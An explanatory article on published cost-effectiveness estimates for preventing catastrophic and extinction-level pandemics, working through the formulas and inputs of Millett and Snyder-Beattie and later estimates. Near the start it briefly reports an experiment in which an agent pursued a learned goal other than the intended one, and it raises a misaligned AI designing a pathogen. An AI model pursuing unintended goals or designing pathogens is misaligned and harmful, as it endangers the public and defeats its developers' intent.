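# Cost-effectiveness estimates for biosecurity, and whether they hold for pandemics caused by AI

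## What do these estimates measure?

Biosecurity is the work of preventing outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether natural or deliberate, and limiting the damage from those that occur. Most of this work deals with outbreaks of a familiar size. A much smaller literature covers pandemics that would kill everyone, where the main worry is an engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that someone deliberately modified or designed. No such pandemic has ever happened, and the probability may be very low. But one would kill billions of people, so even a slight reduction in that probability could be worth a great deal, and several researchers have tried to estimate what a slight reduction would cost. They give their results in dollars per year of life saved or dollars per unit of reduction in extinction risk, which is the probability that all humans die within a stated period, usually a century.

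Those estimates mostly assumed human attackers or laboratory accidents. An AI system that designed a pathogen in pursuit of its own goals would be a different sort of attacker. The same money might not buy the same protection against it, and might do more good in research on AI itself.

### What the money buys

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts biosecurity defences by when they act. Before an outbreak, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. Once an outbreak has begun, early-detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine can slow it, and stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment help societies recover. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the viral families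 most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and pathogen-agnostic wastewater monitoring, which looks for signs of pathogens that nobody has yet identified.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. This can happen because the goal they gave it did not fully capture what they wanted, or because it learned a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment funding pays for people to study how such errors arise, examine the internal workings of models for signs of trouble, or build ways for some AI systems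 to oversee others. The same report calls alignment "an open scientific problem", so this money buys only a chance of a solution, whereas money for respirators at least buys the equipment.

Spending on biosecurity and spending on AI alignment overlap only in protecting against pandemics caused by a misaligned AI. A respirator protects its wearer no matter who released the pathogen, but it does nothing about an AI that attacks by some other route. Successful alignment would prevent attacks by misaligned AI, whatever the method, but human attackers would remain.

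### The formula

A cost-effectiveness estimate divides what a programme costs by what it achieves, and leaves the achievement in its own unit, such as years of life. (Cost-benefit analysis goes a step further and puts a money value on the achievement too.) Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, gave the calculation for biological threats a compact form:

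cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme, N is the number of events expected over the period, and L is the number of life-years lost in each event. R is the relative risk reduction, which is the share of the risk that the programme removes. The denominator is the expected number of life-years the programme saves.

In an invented example of the formula, a town expects two serious floods in the coming century. Each would kill 100 people who would otherwise have lived another 50 years, a loss of 5,000 life-years per flood. A $20 million embankment would prevent a tenth of the total loss, saving 2 × 5,000 × 10% = 1,000 life-years at $20,000 each. The table compares this example with an invented programme against human extinction, for a world of 8 billion people.

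| Term | Flood | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost | $20 million | $20 billion |
| N, expected events in the century | 2 | 0.01 |
| L, life-years lost per event | 5,000 | 400 billion |
| R, relative risk reduction | 10% | 1% |
| N × L × R, life-years saved in expectation | 1,000 | 40 million |
| Cost per life-year | $20,000 | $500 |

Extinction can happen at most once, so N is its probability, here 1%. The programme in the right-hand column costs a thousand times as much as the embankment and removes a far smaller share of the risk of a far less likely event, but its estimated cost per life-year is still forty times lower because L is so large. A large L has this effect in all estimates of this kind. L here covers only people now alive. Whether it should also cover people not yet born is a separate dispute, and counting them, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie do, multiplies L by tens of thousands.

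The flood figures could come from records, but there are no records of human extinction, so N and R in the right-hand column have to be estimated by judgement. Errors in N and R multiply, so if each could be ten times too high or too low, the true cost per life-year could be anywhere from $5 to $50,000. For this reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their results only for comparing orders of magnitude.

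### Units, and how to convert them

A life-year is one year of one person's life. Health economists often adjust it for the person's health, which gives the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether medicines are worth their price to the health service, uses the QALY to combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life.

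Writers on catastrophic risk tend to use a different unit, the basis point of risk, which is a cut of 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) in the absolute probability of existential catastrophe. If extinction would kill all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by one basis point saves 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation. A programme that costs $20 billion per basis point then costs $20 billion ÷ 800,000 = $25,000 per life. At 50 remaining years per person, that is $500 per life-year, which matches the figure in the table because 1% of a 1% risk is one basis point. At 40 years per person, it would be $625.

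The 800,000 lives are saved "in expectation", which means the figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a count of people the programme will save. Either everyone dies or, in nearly all cases, people survive for reasons other than the programme. Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing a very large set of worlds that resemble ours and differ wherever we are uncertain. If the programme cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points, it averts one in one of every thousand such worlds. In their example for the United States, a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The cut therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which comes to 181,500 lives over 330 million people.

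Converting existential risk into deaths avoided can mislead in two ways. Existential risk includes not only extinction but also outcomes in which people survive and humanity permanently loses most of its future value, so reducing it by a basis point may avoid fewer than 800,000 deaths. The result also depends on the period covered. A 17% risk over a century, if it stays constant, is only about 1.85% over a decade, so a programme that removes a tenth of the risk for ten years reduces total risk far less than one that does so for a hundred.

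The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death this year, and that each would pay $1,420 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death in expectation, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. Economists estimate the individual amounts by asking people, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. The $14.2 million is the official US figure for 2025 in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it increased because prices and incomes rose.

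The economist Charles Jones applies this unit to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He multiplies a rounder $10 million by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. This is a bold extrapolation, because a 1% risk is a hundred times the change in risk that such studies often consider. Willingness to pay cannot keep growing in proportion to the risk, since hardly anyone could pay $14.2 million to escape certain death.

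### Relative and absolute, average and marginal

R is a relative reduction in risk, while basis points measure an absolute reduction, and confusing the two can lead to errors of orders of magnitude. Suppose the chance that an engineered pandemic ends humanity this century is 2%. A programme with an R of 1% then reduces that chance by 0.02 percentage points, or 2 basis points. If the chance is only 0.02%, the same programme with the same R reduces it by 0.02 basis points, so each basis point costs a hundred times as much.

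An absolute reduction can also sound modest when the relative reduction is large. Shulman and Thornley put the frequency of pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 at about one a century, or 1% a year, and propose to lower that by 0.2 percentage points, which would prevent a fifth of such pandemics. They consider this easily achievable. For extinction risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a relative reduction of only 1%, because they reasoned that anyone designing a pathogen to cause extinction would design it to get past medical defences.

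AI could push N and R in opposite directions. If it makes attacks more likely, N rises, and a programme with the same R saves more lives for the same money. But R will fall if attackers can choose a pathogen that existing defences do not stop. If N rises tenfold and R falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the cost per life-year does not change.

R also depends on how much has already been spent. Jones separates the size of the risk from the share of it that money can remove at all, and separates both from how quickly money removes that share. His model amounts to:

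remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^y]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ the share of it that can be removed, ξ the fraction of that removable part that one year's worth of national output would eliminate, and y the number of such years spent. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. The first year's worth of output lowers the risk by 25 basis points, from 1% to 0.75%. The second lowers it by 12.5, to 0.625%, and the third by only 6.25. No amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%. These values are illustrative; Jones varies them widely, and nobody has measured them. But the diminishing returns reflect the usual assumption that people take the best opportunities first.

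After three years' worth of output, spending has bought an average of about 14.6 basis points per unit, but the last, or marginal, unit bought 6.25. A formula with one C and one R gives the average over a whole programme. Someone deciding where to spend the next million dollars needs the marginal figure, which is usually worse than the average. It can be better if the programme is an expensive bundle and the money can go to its best part alone.

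### Estimates and thresholds

A figure such as "$25,000 per life" can be an estimate of what a programme spends for each life it saves, or the most that a funder is willing to pay to save one. Evidence about the programme bears on the estimate, but the funder's limit depends on its values, its budget and what else the money could do.

For example, after a government decision, NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000. A medicine with an estimated cost of £33,000 per QALY now falls within the range, though neither the medicine nor the evidence for it has changed. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. For ultra-rare diseases, it accepts up to £300,000 per QALY.

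The value of a statistical life also works as a threshold. Shulman and Thornley project that a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and save those 181,500 American lives, or about $2.2 million per life before discounting for delay. The package passes because this is far below the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a life. The comparison doesn't make the $2.2 million figure more certain, because that figure still depends on a judgement about how much risk the package removes.

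Valuing all 800,000 lives in a basis point at the American figure would give a threshold of over $11 trillion. No private funder has that much money, and one with a fixed budget has to set its threshold by what its money could buy elsewhere. Some use a last-dollar estimate, a forecast of what the least effective dollar they expect to spend would achieve, and turn down anything that promises less per dollar. The forecast is an estimate of effect that the funder then uses as a threshold. Estimates of effect and thresholds are both expressed in dollars per basis point, so they are easy to confuse, but a funder's willingness to pay $100 million for a basis point is not evidence that $100 million will buy one.

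## How did the 2017 estimate arrive at its cost per life-year?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century would save life-years at a cost of between 12.5 cents and $1,600 each, by reducing the risk that a pandemic ends humanity. The range is wide because they estimated that risk in three ways, and the results differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Even $1,600 is low by the standards of health spending, because they counted about 10 quadrillion (10^16) future life-years, a figure from an earlier paper about asteroids.

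### The asteroid calculation

Ten years earlier, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated that preventing asteroid impacts large enough to kill everyone would cost about $2.50 per life-year. The estimate was for a hypothetical programme to find all near-Earth asteroids over the next century and deflect any on course to hit Earth.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie followed him both in treating extinction as an ordinary cost-effectiveness problem and in how they counted the life-years it would destroy. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, lasted over 1.6 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts 1 to 2 million. If 10 billion people were alive at any one time for the next 1.6 million years, they would live 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. They used this figure as L. They assumed that humanity would survive every other danger for all that time, which is open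 to objection. But they could have chosen a far larger number, since the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

Asteroids are an easier case than pandemics because geologists and astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth, but the cost estimate still depends heavily on guesswork. A later update, *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021), estimated the cost-effectiveness of detection work that astronomers had already done for about $600 million. The chance of an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. He also assumed that early detection would give a 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage, a figure he calls a placeholder. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the work cost about $18,000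 per life saved in expectation, or $360 per life-year at 50 years per life. That is more than a hundred times Matheny's figure, though the two estimates cover different programmes and are not directly comparable. Newberry's figure would fall to $18 per life-year if early detection were certain to avert the damage.

### Three estimates of the risk

No pandemic has ever killed everyone, so researchers cannot estimate the risk of one by counting past events. There are reasons to doubt that one could happen. The disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade every countermeasure, and natural selection may work against pathogens that kill nearly all their hosts. But diseases from Europe nearly wiped out some Native American peoples (the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population), and disease has driven at least one mammal species, a rat on Christmas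 Island, to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that the risk is small but not zero, and tried three methods to estimate it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's Model 1 is a survey. In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report a median estimate of 2% for human extinction in an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction in a natural one. They advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and expected several cognitive biases to have affected the rest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that nobody had checked how well the respondents' probabilities matched past events.

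They used the two medians as the ends of a range, so N runs from 0.0005 to 0.02. The lower end is therefore an estimate for natural pandemics and has nothing to do with weapons. (The same respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. The questionnaire had no separate category for a pandemic caused by an AI.)

Model 2 starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic if they got out. In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The National Institutes of Health then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, $1.1 million to analyse the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a report from an infectious-disease news service. Gryphon put the chance of a global pandemic from an accident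 in such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie built on this in three steps:

1. They doubled it, because Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.
2. They multiplied it by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.
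3. They multiplied that by 1 in 10,000, their figure for the chance that such a pandemic would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The result is between 1.6 and 80 chances in 100 million each year. Over a century N is therefore between 0.0000016 and 0.00008.

Step 3 matters most and has the least support. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and also excessively conservative. The figure has to cover both a scientist who sets out to do harm and an outbreak from which civilisation never recovers. Life-years would cost a hundredth as much if the true figure were 1 in 100, and a hundred times as much if it were 1 in a million. The top of the range in step 2, 0.8% a year, means an average of 0.8 research-related pandemics per century, which would be reason enough to improve laboratory safety even if none of them could threaten the species.

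Model 3 extrapolates from smaller attacks and wars. Researchers had found that casualties from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in casualties makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, that factor is about three. An attack with more than 1,000 casualties is then about 30 times rarer than one with a single casualty. If the pattern continues all the way up, the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is

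(5 billion)^–0.5 = 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, close to the historical rate. They also assumed that if an attack killed enough people to cause a collapse, there was a 10% chance that the collapse would kill the survivors. They estimated an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million each year.

They made the same calculation for war, using data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. The exponent for war is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war begins about every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for one in ten of the wars on that scale, and that one in ten of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million each year.

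The paper presents its figures for terrorism and war as the two ends of a range, which is odd because they describe separate dangers and the world faces both. Added together, they come to 1.9 in a million a year, which would make the cost per life-year about $13, slightly below the bottom of the published range for Model 3.

This is a large extrapolation. In the bioterrorism data that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one incident, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone, and it killed five people. The power law has to hold over nine more tenfold increases to reach 5 billion deaths, and a small error in the exponent grows with each one. If the exponent were 0.6 instead of 0.5, an attack that kills 5 billion people would be nine times rarer, and the cost per life-year would be nine times higher.

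The three models disagree most about how likely a very bad pandemic is to cause human extinction. The survey's median estimates were a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people and a 2% chance of one that causes extinction, which suggests that respondents thought about one in five of those pandemics would kill everyone. In Model 3, one in ten catastrophes that kill over 5 billion people ends in extinction. In Model 2, only one pandemic in 10,000 does, partly because most of the pandemics it covers would be far smaller. Gryphon expected an escaped natural flu virus to kill between 4 million and 80 million people. There are not enough data to establish the right probability for any of the models.

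### The price of the programme

After estimating the risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed figures for the cost and effect of a programme to reduce it. The United States alone planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but they knew of no study that had measured how much this spending reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic. They turned to the World Bank's *People, pathogens and our planet* (2012), a study of the cost of preventing and controlling new zoonotic diseases (those that pass from animals to people). They used its estimates that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics.

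A hundred years at that rate would cost $190 billion to $340 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie settled on "on the order of $250 billion", reasoning that upkeep would be cheaper than the initial work but that the whole system would need occasional upgrades. The World Bank (2021) later gave the same annual range as the cost of building and running such systems.

The World Bank's 20% was a share of pandemics prevented, and the bank was writing about natural outbreaks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the figure to bioterrorism and biological warfare, and treated it as a share of deaths prevented. They had some grounds for this, because much of what a health system does is the same whatever the source of an outbreak. Doctors who identify a disease quickly give everyone else more time to keep their distance and researchers more time to work on a treatment. Even without a vaccine or a drug,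 nursing patients through their symptoms can greatly reduce the share who die.

For extinction, the 2017 paper cuts R from 20% to 1% to allow for a designer who plans around medical defences. Lowering R is sensible, but the size of the cut is a guess. The paper describes the 1% as conservative but offers no evidence that health systems would achieve even that much against a capable designer.

The 2017 paper also applied the 1% to every extinction estimate, including the 0.05% for natural pandemics, which have no designer. Keeping R at 20% for natural pandemics would have reduced the cost per life-year from $5 to 25 cents. A lower R could be justified on the grounds that a natural disease deadly enough to end humanity must already have defeated medicine, but that differs from the argument in the paper and would need its own estimate of R.

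### The results

The upper end of the survey range gives the cheapest result in the paper. N is 0.02, L is 10^16 life-years and R is 1%, so the programme saves

0.02 × 10^16 × 1% = 2 × 10^12 life-years.

Dividing $250 billion by 2 × 10^12 gives $0.125 per life-year. The table has all the paper's undiscounted results. The first three rows are for biological attacks on a historical scale, which the paper calls incidents, events and disasters. In these rows, L is measured in deaths, and each death counts as 50 life-years.

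| Threat | N, expected number in a century | L, loss each time | R | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 lives | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 lives | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 lives | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, Model 1 (survey) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, Model 2 (laboratories) | 1.6 × 10^–6 to 8 × 10^–5 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
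| Extinction, Model 3 (power law) | 5 × 10^–5 to 1.4 × 10^–4 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

The paper's text gives a figure of 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, but its table uses 10^16. Using the larger figure would lower every extinction cost by about 38%, so 12.5 cents would become 8 cents and $1,600 would become roughly $1,000. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The least favourable result for extinction risk, $1,600 per life-year, is still about 150 times cheaper than the most favourable result for disasters, $250,000. From this, Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity. Nobody would spend $250 billion to prevent incidents that kill a handful of people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that there are cheaper ways to prevent them, such as better policing, and they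 expect that there are far cheaper ways to reduce extinction risk too.

The table also counts the full $250 billion as the cost of each row's reduction, although the same money would buy all the reductions at once. Savings from preventing ordinary outbreaks might even cover the cost. The World Bank has put the cost of such systems in developing countries at about $3 billion a year and the savings from fewer epidemics and pandemics at up to $37 billion. If that is right, the programme is worth funding even without its effect on extinction risk, and any reduction in that risk comes at no extra cost. A funder who wanted to know what additional money would do to reduce extinction risk would then have to look at another programme.

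### What happens when the future counts for less

Few governments would accept an estimate in which nearly all the benefit goes to people who will live thousands of years from now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore repeated the calculation with a discount rate, which gives costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. A life-year a century from now counts for 37% of one today at a rate of 1% a year, and less than 1% at a rate of 5%. At either rate, the life-years in the distant future, which make up most of L, count for almost nothing.

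| Extinction risk from | Cost per life-year at 1% | Cost per life-year at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (survey) | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Model 2 (laboratories) | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Model 3 (power law) | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Discounting raises the cost per life-year by three to five orders of magnitude. The choice between a 1% and a 5% discount rate makes much less difference, partly because a higher rate also discounts the programme's future costs more heavily.

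Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare these figures with $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, a common upper limit for health spending in rich countries. If the survey is about right, preventing extinction is cost-effective by this standard even for people who care only about the near future. If Model 2 or Model 3 is right, it isn't, and they say healthcare would then be the better purchase. They put the threshold at an extinction risk of 0.0001 a year. Their own numbers imply a much lower threshold, because the cost is only $52,000 at a risk of 0.000005 a year, the bottom of the survey range.

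They also argue that, even with discounting and the lower risk estimates, a biosecurity budget should go to the worst cases before the small ones. This holds when the worst cases are compared with the smallest attacks, but not when they are compared with disasters. Preventing disasters costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year in the undiscounted table. Discounting at 5% would raise that roughly threefold at most, since the victims would have lived their lost years within about half a century. The range for Model 2, the laboratory model, is $330,000 to $16 million, which overlaps with the range for disasters and extends well above it. The paper therefore gives someone who discounts the future and trusts the laboratory model no clear reason to put preventing extinction ahead of preventing an attack that kills tens of thousands.

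### Measured inputs and guesses

The inputs vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks | About 1 a year | Historical records |
| Wars | 1 every two years | Records of 97 wars, 1820–1997 |
| Power-law exponents | 0.5 and 0.41 | Records of much smaller events, extrapolated |
| Pandemic from a US laboratory accident | 0.002%–0.1% a year | Gryphon's risk assessment |
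| Extinction by 2100 | 0.05% and 2% | Opinions of conference participants |
| Step from pandemic or mass death to extinction | 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 | Guesses |
| C | $250 billion | A World Bank costing, stretched to a century |
| R for ordinary attacks | 20% | A World Bank figure for pandemics, stretched to attacks |
| R for extinction | 1% | A guess |
| L | 10^16 life-years | Analogy with how long other species lasted |

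Even the historical records require judgement. Historians count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved that rate because many of those uses came during wars between great powers, which are rare. Such judgements are ordinary in risk analysis and change the results by a factor of two, whereas each guess in the lower half of the table could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

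Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the ranking of extinction above ordinary attacks does not depend on C, because a change in the programme's cost changes every row in the same proportion. The ranking also doesn't depend much on the other guesses, as long as future generations count in full. Even in the worst case of Model 2, R could be 150 times too high, with a true value of less than 0.01%, before extinction no longer ranked above disasters. In the worst case of Model 3, it could be 5,000 times too high. This margin comes almost entirely from L, so it disappears under discounting.

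Model 3 also gives a reason to prioritize large attacks that does not depend on counting future people. If terrorist attacks with ten times the casualties are only three times rarer, they account for about three times as many expected deaths, so most expected deaths come from the few largest attacks. Most American deaths from terrorism happened on a single day in 2001, which fits this pattern. But this argument shows only that very large attacks deserve more attention than small ones, and it fails beyond the size at which the power law stops holding.

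However, errors in C, N, L or R do change the cost per life-year itself. If R for extinction is 0.01% instead of 1%, the 12.5 cents becomes $12.50 and the $1,600 becomes $160,000. A hundredfold error in C, N or L could change the results by as much. This is a problem for anyone choosing between biosecurity and another way to reduce extinction risk, such as alignment research. L is nearly the same for both and mostly cancels out, so the comparison depends on C, N and R, which have little effect on the ranking within biosecurity.

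The figure is also of limited use to a funder because it covers general health systems, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie would not fund first if extinction were their only concern. They suggest contingency plans for the worst case, diagnostic tools that work on unknown pathogens, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2017 the treaty's three support staff cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that even a huge increase in staff working to control biological weapons would cost far less than rebuilding health systems, but they did not estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

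### Uncertainty and future technology

Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that even their wide ranges could be many orders of magnitude away from the true risk, and they argue that this uncertainty is not reassuring. A very low estimate leaves much more room for the true risk to be higher than lower. To take an invented example, suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. This argument is sound for N but not for R, because doubt about whether a programme works is no reason to think it works better than expected.

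The largest omission, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own account, is future technology. Models 2 and 3 rely on past research, attacks and wars, so they cannot reflect what would happen if advanced biological weapons became much cheaper and easier to make. They considered this the primary source of future risk, but left it out because any number for it would have been more contentious than the ones they had. The survey is a partial exception because its respondents could consider new technology, but they answered in 2008, and forecasters have produced newer probabilities since. Technology could also reduce the risk, since better vaccines, treatments and surveillance might cut the chance of extinction by disease by many orders of magnitude.

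Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered only human attackers. They discuss states that might want a deterrent, and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. Conn (2017) reports in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks* that in a companion paper they attributed the vast majority of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency rather than nature. The distinction matters to the estimate because R fell from 20% to 1% because of what a deliberate designer could do. How far R should fall depends on how capable the designer is, and as of 2017 no group outside government had had the means to attempt a catastrophic attack.

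Their advice to funders was more modest than the 12.5-cent estimate might suggest. They wanted spending on extinction-level risks to increase, but not at the expense of all other health work, some of which also reduces those risks. They wanted more research into the size of the risks first, so that funders would not commit large sums "on the basis of unreliable evidence".

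## What do other estimates of pandemic preparedness find?

Other published estimates of the cost of pandemic preparedness range from about $400 per year of healthy life to $2.2 million per life saved. The 2017 paper found extinction so cheap to prevent because it gave weight to the distant future. Most of the other estimates do not, and they still differ by orders of magnitude. Several are for reducing extinction risk, while others cover pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza and leave out extinction.

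### A floor for a foundation's last dollar

In January 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described one such estimate in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The foundation expected to give away billions of dollars over several decades and wanted a last-dollar estimate to judge its grants against.

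Open Philanthropy could use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, as a benchmark for its work on poverty. Recipients are roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, and there are so many of them that the charity could absorb the foundation's whole fortune with little loss of effectiveness. Cotra looked for an equivalent among programmes that reduce existential risk. She chose biosecurity because biological research is expensive and already employs many people whom a funder could hire, whereas work on AI risk consisted more of thinking, which costs less.

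The programme would pay for research to speed up the response to any new pathogen. Developing and distributing a vaccine or antiviral drug took several months to a year, and Cotra thought that heavy spending in many areas could shorten this to a month or a few weeks. The money would go to vaccines that protect against a whole family of viruses, to stockpiles, and to tools for identifying a new virus on the spot and finding drugs against it with less trial and error.

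She assumed that humanity would learn to do all this eventually, so the programme would only bring the date forward. If the technology arrives in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit is a share of one year's existential risk from pandemics:

reduction in risk = years gained × annual risk × share of that risk the technology removes

Spending billions of dollars to save a small fraction of a world worked out to about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. If only people now alive count, this equals the $25,000 per life calculated earlier. Cotra considered this a good price because $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output.

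In the interview, Cotra explained this structure but did not give the annual risk, the share removed or the exact cost, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the programme costs $10 billion and gains one year. At $20 billion per basis point, it would have to remove half a basis point of risk. The 2008 Oxford survey put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2% by 2100, or roughly 2 basis points a year, so the new technology would have to remove a quarter of the risk in the year gained, which is ambitious but conceivable. The 2017 paper's power-law estimate for terrorism, however, is only 0.014 basis points a year. Even if the technology removed all of that risk, the programme would cost over $700 billion per basis point.

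Cotra meant the figure as a conservative floor on the good a dollar does. She thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time, and she expected the foundation to spread its money over several areas, so its last dollar would probably do more good than this. She wanted to establish only that Open Philanthropy could spend everything it had on existential risk and still get a reasonable return. Her floor implies that a basis point should cost $20 billion or less. But the estimate is conservative only in its choice of programme. If the assumed annual risk is too high, the true cost of a basis point through this programme could be far above $20 billion.

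### Counting only people who are alive

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) excludes future generations to test a common belief that reducing extinction risk is worthwhile only for those who think it good to create more happy people. A person-affecting view values making existing people better off and gives little or no value to creating happy people.

There were 7.6 billion people in 2018, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Lewis subtracted one from the other to get 32.5 remaining years each, or 247 billion life-years if everyone died at once. (This is a little low, because someone who has reached 38 can expect to outlive the average newborn.) He put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% this century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of one year's risk. Multiplying these figures gives

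0.0001 × 1% × 247 billion = 247,000 life-years,

at about $4,000 each.

Lewis used ranges rather than single numbers for his inputs. In his model, the $1 billion saves around 330,000 life-years, or $3,000 each, but he reports a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The gap probably comes from how he took the average. If a $1 billion programme is equally likely to save 100,000 or 900,000 life-years, the cost per life-year is either $10,000 or $1,100, which averages about $5,600. But the programme saves 500,000 life-years on average, at $2,000 each. Dividing the cost by the average number of life-years saved is the better method for someone who wants to save as many life-years as possible, so Lewis's programme is more cost-effective than his $9,200 mean suggests.

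The weakest input is the assumption that $1 billion a year would reduce extinction risk by 1%. Lewis based it loosely on Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who had guessed that $250 billion over a century would remove 1% of the extinction risk from disease, so his result does not independently support theirs. He lowered the cost to $100 billion over a century and applied the 1% to extinction from any cause, although a health system cannot prevent a nuclear war.

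Lewis's answer would be very different under another guess about how much risk the spending removes. A commenter on the essay had helped build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. The model assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk from 7% to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher each year, that is £5 billion for 100 basis points, or about £2 per QALY. The commenter had come to think this cost was too low by at least a factor of 10 to 100. Lewis's assumption amounts to $100 billion per basis point, more than a thousand times the model's £50 million.

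Lewis concluded that, at about $10,000 per life-year, reducing extinction risk compares badly with the best global health programmes but well with additional healthcare in rich countries. He noted that the risk is probably lower now than it will be later in the century, which would make spending now less effective. Another reader pointed out that measures against an extinction-level pandemic would also prevent some pandemics that kill 100 million people, which the estimate had left out. Since those pandemics are much more likely, the reader thought that including them might raise the benefit tenfold.

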